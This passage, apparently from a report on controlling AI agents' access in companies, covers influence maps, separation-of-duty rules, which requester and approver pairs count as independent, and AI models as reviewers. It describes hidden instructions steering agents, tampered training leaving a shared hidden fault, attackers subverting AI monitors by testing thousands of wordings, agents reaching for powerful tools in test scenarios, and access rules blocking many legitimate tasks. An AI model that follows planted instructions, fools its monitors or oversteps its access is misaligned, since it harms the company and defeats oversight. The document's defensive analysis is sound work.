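where D is the depth of the smallest part of the company that contains both resources, and F is a multiplier from 1 to 2 for how sensitive they are. A support ticket and a staff record from the personnel department have only the whole company in common, so D is 0. With F at 1.35, the distance is 0.675. Two resources in the same department have a D of 1, so their distance is at most 0.25. If the company sets its threshold at 0.4, the map includes an arrow from the support agent to the access agent, and somebody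 can decide whether a person should approve what passes between them.

The company has to choose the threshold itself. An arrow shows only that influence is possible. Parisel illustrates the method on an example company, so it's hard to know how many false alarms the method would raise in a real company. Still, a review that follows chains of agents is likely to find problems that a list of permissions wouldn't show.

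Parkinson and colleagues propose a simpler defence in which no agent may have all three of untrusted text, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change things. They count everything the agent has held since its session began, because it can remember private data after its permission to read that data has expired. Time-limited access therefore protects less than it seems to, unless the system also wipes the agent's memory.

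Noyan tested rules of this kind, which stop an agent from holding both permissions in a forbidden pair. When the software that predicts permissions was working, the rules added nothing. When Noyan switched it off, they reduced the risk score of three departments' permissions by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would never have used both permissions in the forbidden pair. Letting the agent hold both permissions and stopping it when it tries to use the second would probably be better, but Noyan has not yet tested this.

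### Who counts as the second party

An AI agent may request a change, approve it or do both, so a company that requires a second party's approval has to decide which pairs of requester and approver count as two separate parties. The ratings below are based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Pair | Catches an agent's mistake | Stops a dishonest requester | Stops a hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
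| An agent and the person who gave it the task | Sometimes | No | Sometimes |
| Two copies of one model | Sometimes | No, if the requester directs both | Rarely, if both read the text |
| Two different models | More often | No, if the requester directs both | Sometimes |
| An agent and an uninvolved person | Usually, if the person has time to look | Yes | Usually, if the person sees the real operation |

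For a high-impact change, an AI agent and the person it works for should count as one party, whether the agent writes the change and the person approves it or the other way around. Suppose Dana asks her agent to write a change and then approves it herself. She may notice that the agent has misunderstood her, so her approval has some value. But she wants the work finished and may not look closely. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. (The company behind the survey sells a code-checking tool.) If Dana is dishonest, or a thief is using her account, her approval adds no protection.

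When a second copy of the same model reviews an agent's proposed operation, it may catch a slip, particularly if it doesn't see the first copy's reasoning. But both copies have the same training and so the same blind spots, and if somebody tampered with that training, they also have the same hidden fault. The second copy may therefore add as little protection as a colleague who mostly trusts the requester's explanation.

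Two models from different companies are better at catching mistakes than two copies of the same model, because they fail in different ways. In the rerun of the 544 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to stop after errors, the Qwen models turned to powerful tools, and Llama-3.1-8B often tried to use tools that didn't exist. But models from different companies still learn from much of the same public text, and an attacker can write a hidden instruction designed to work on both. The pair gives no protection from Dana if she can edit both models' instructions, or from an administrator who holds both sets of credentials.

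**An agent and an uninvolved person** are the only pair of the four that should satisfy a two-party rule for a high-impact change. Eli neither set the task nor controls the agent, so a dishonest Dana would have to deceive or recruit him. The protection depends on what he sees. Parkinson and colleagues recommend building the explanation shown to the approver from facts that the access system holds, such as the original task and the exact permission requested. The agent's own explanation is less trustworthy because a hidden instruction may have shaped it. Eli also needs to receive few enough requests to read each one properly, and an agent can easily produce too many.

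### AI systems as reviewers

The best argument for AI reviewers is that people review badly when they get too many requests. Anthropic's paid testers refused only about one dangerous command in seven, and did worse as the session went on. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired and can read every request in full, at any hour. It is also much easier to test, because a company can send it 10,000 planted requests overnight, far more than it could give a human approver, and measure how many it catches.

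Noyan's results suggest that the reviewer can be much simpler than the agent it limits. The small model had 355 million parameters and ran on the company's own machines. It scored 0.881 on a measure that combines precision with the share of needed permissions it found, compared with 0.886 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger commercial model. The company can also freeze a model it runs itself, so the model's behaviour doesn't change without notice. But judging whether a long script contains a backdoor is harder than predicting permissions from a short request, and a small model might do badly at it.

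The main argument against using AI models as reviewers is that they are vulnerable to deliberate attacks. Parkinson and colleagues cite research in which attackers subverted AI monitors. An attacker with access to the same model can privately try thousands of wordings until one gets approval, then use it wherever that model is a reviewer. Attackers can't do this with a human reviewer. A person who approves a theft can also lose their job or face prosecution, so they have a reason to be careful that an AI system doesn't.

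An AI system can provide most of the benefit of automated review without giving final approval to high-impact changes. It can read every request, block the ones that look dangerous, and send high-impact requests to a person with a list of the risks it found. If it handles 950 of 1,000 requests by itself, all of them low-impact, people have only 50 to read. An attacker who fools the system still has to get a high-impact change past a person.

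An AI reviewer is a gatekeeper in Parisel's sense, since it decides what others may do even if it can't open any files. Anyone who can edit its instructions can get approval for any request that isn't passed on to a person. Two people therefore need to approve any change to those instructions or to the rule that sorts requests into high-impact and low-impact.
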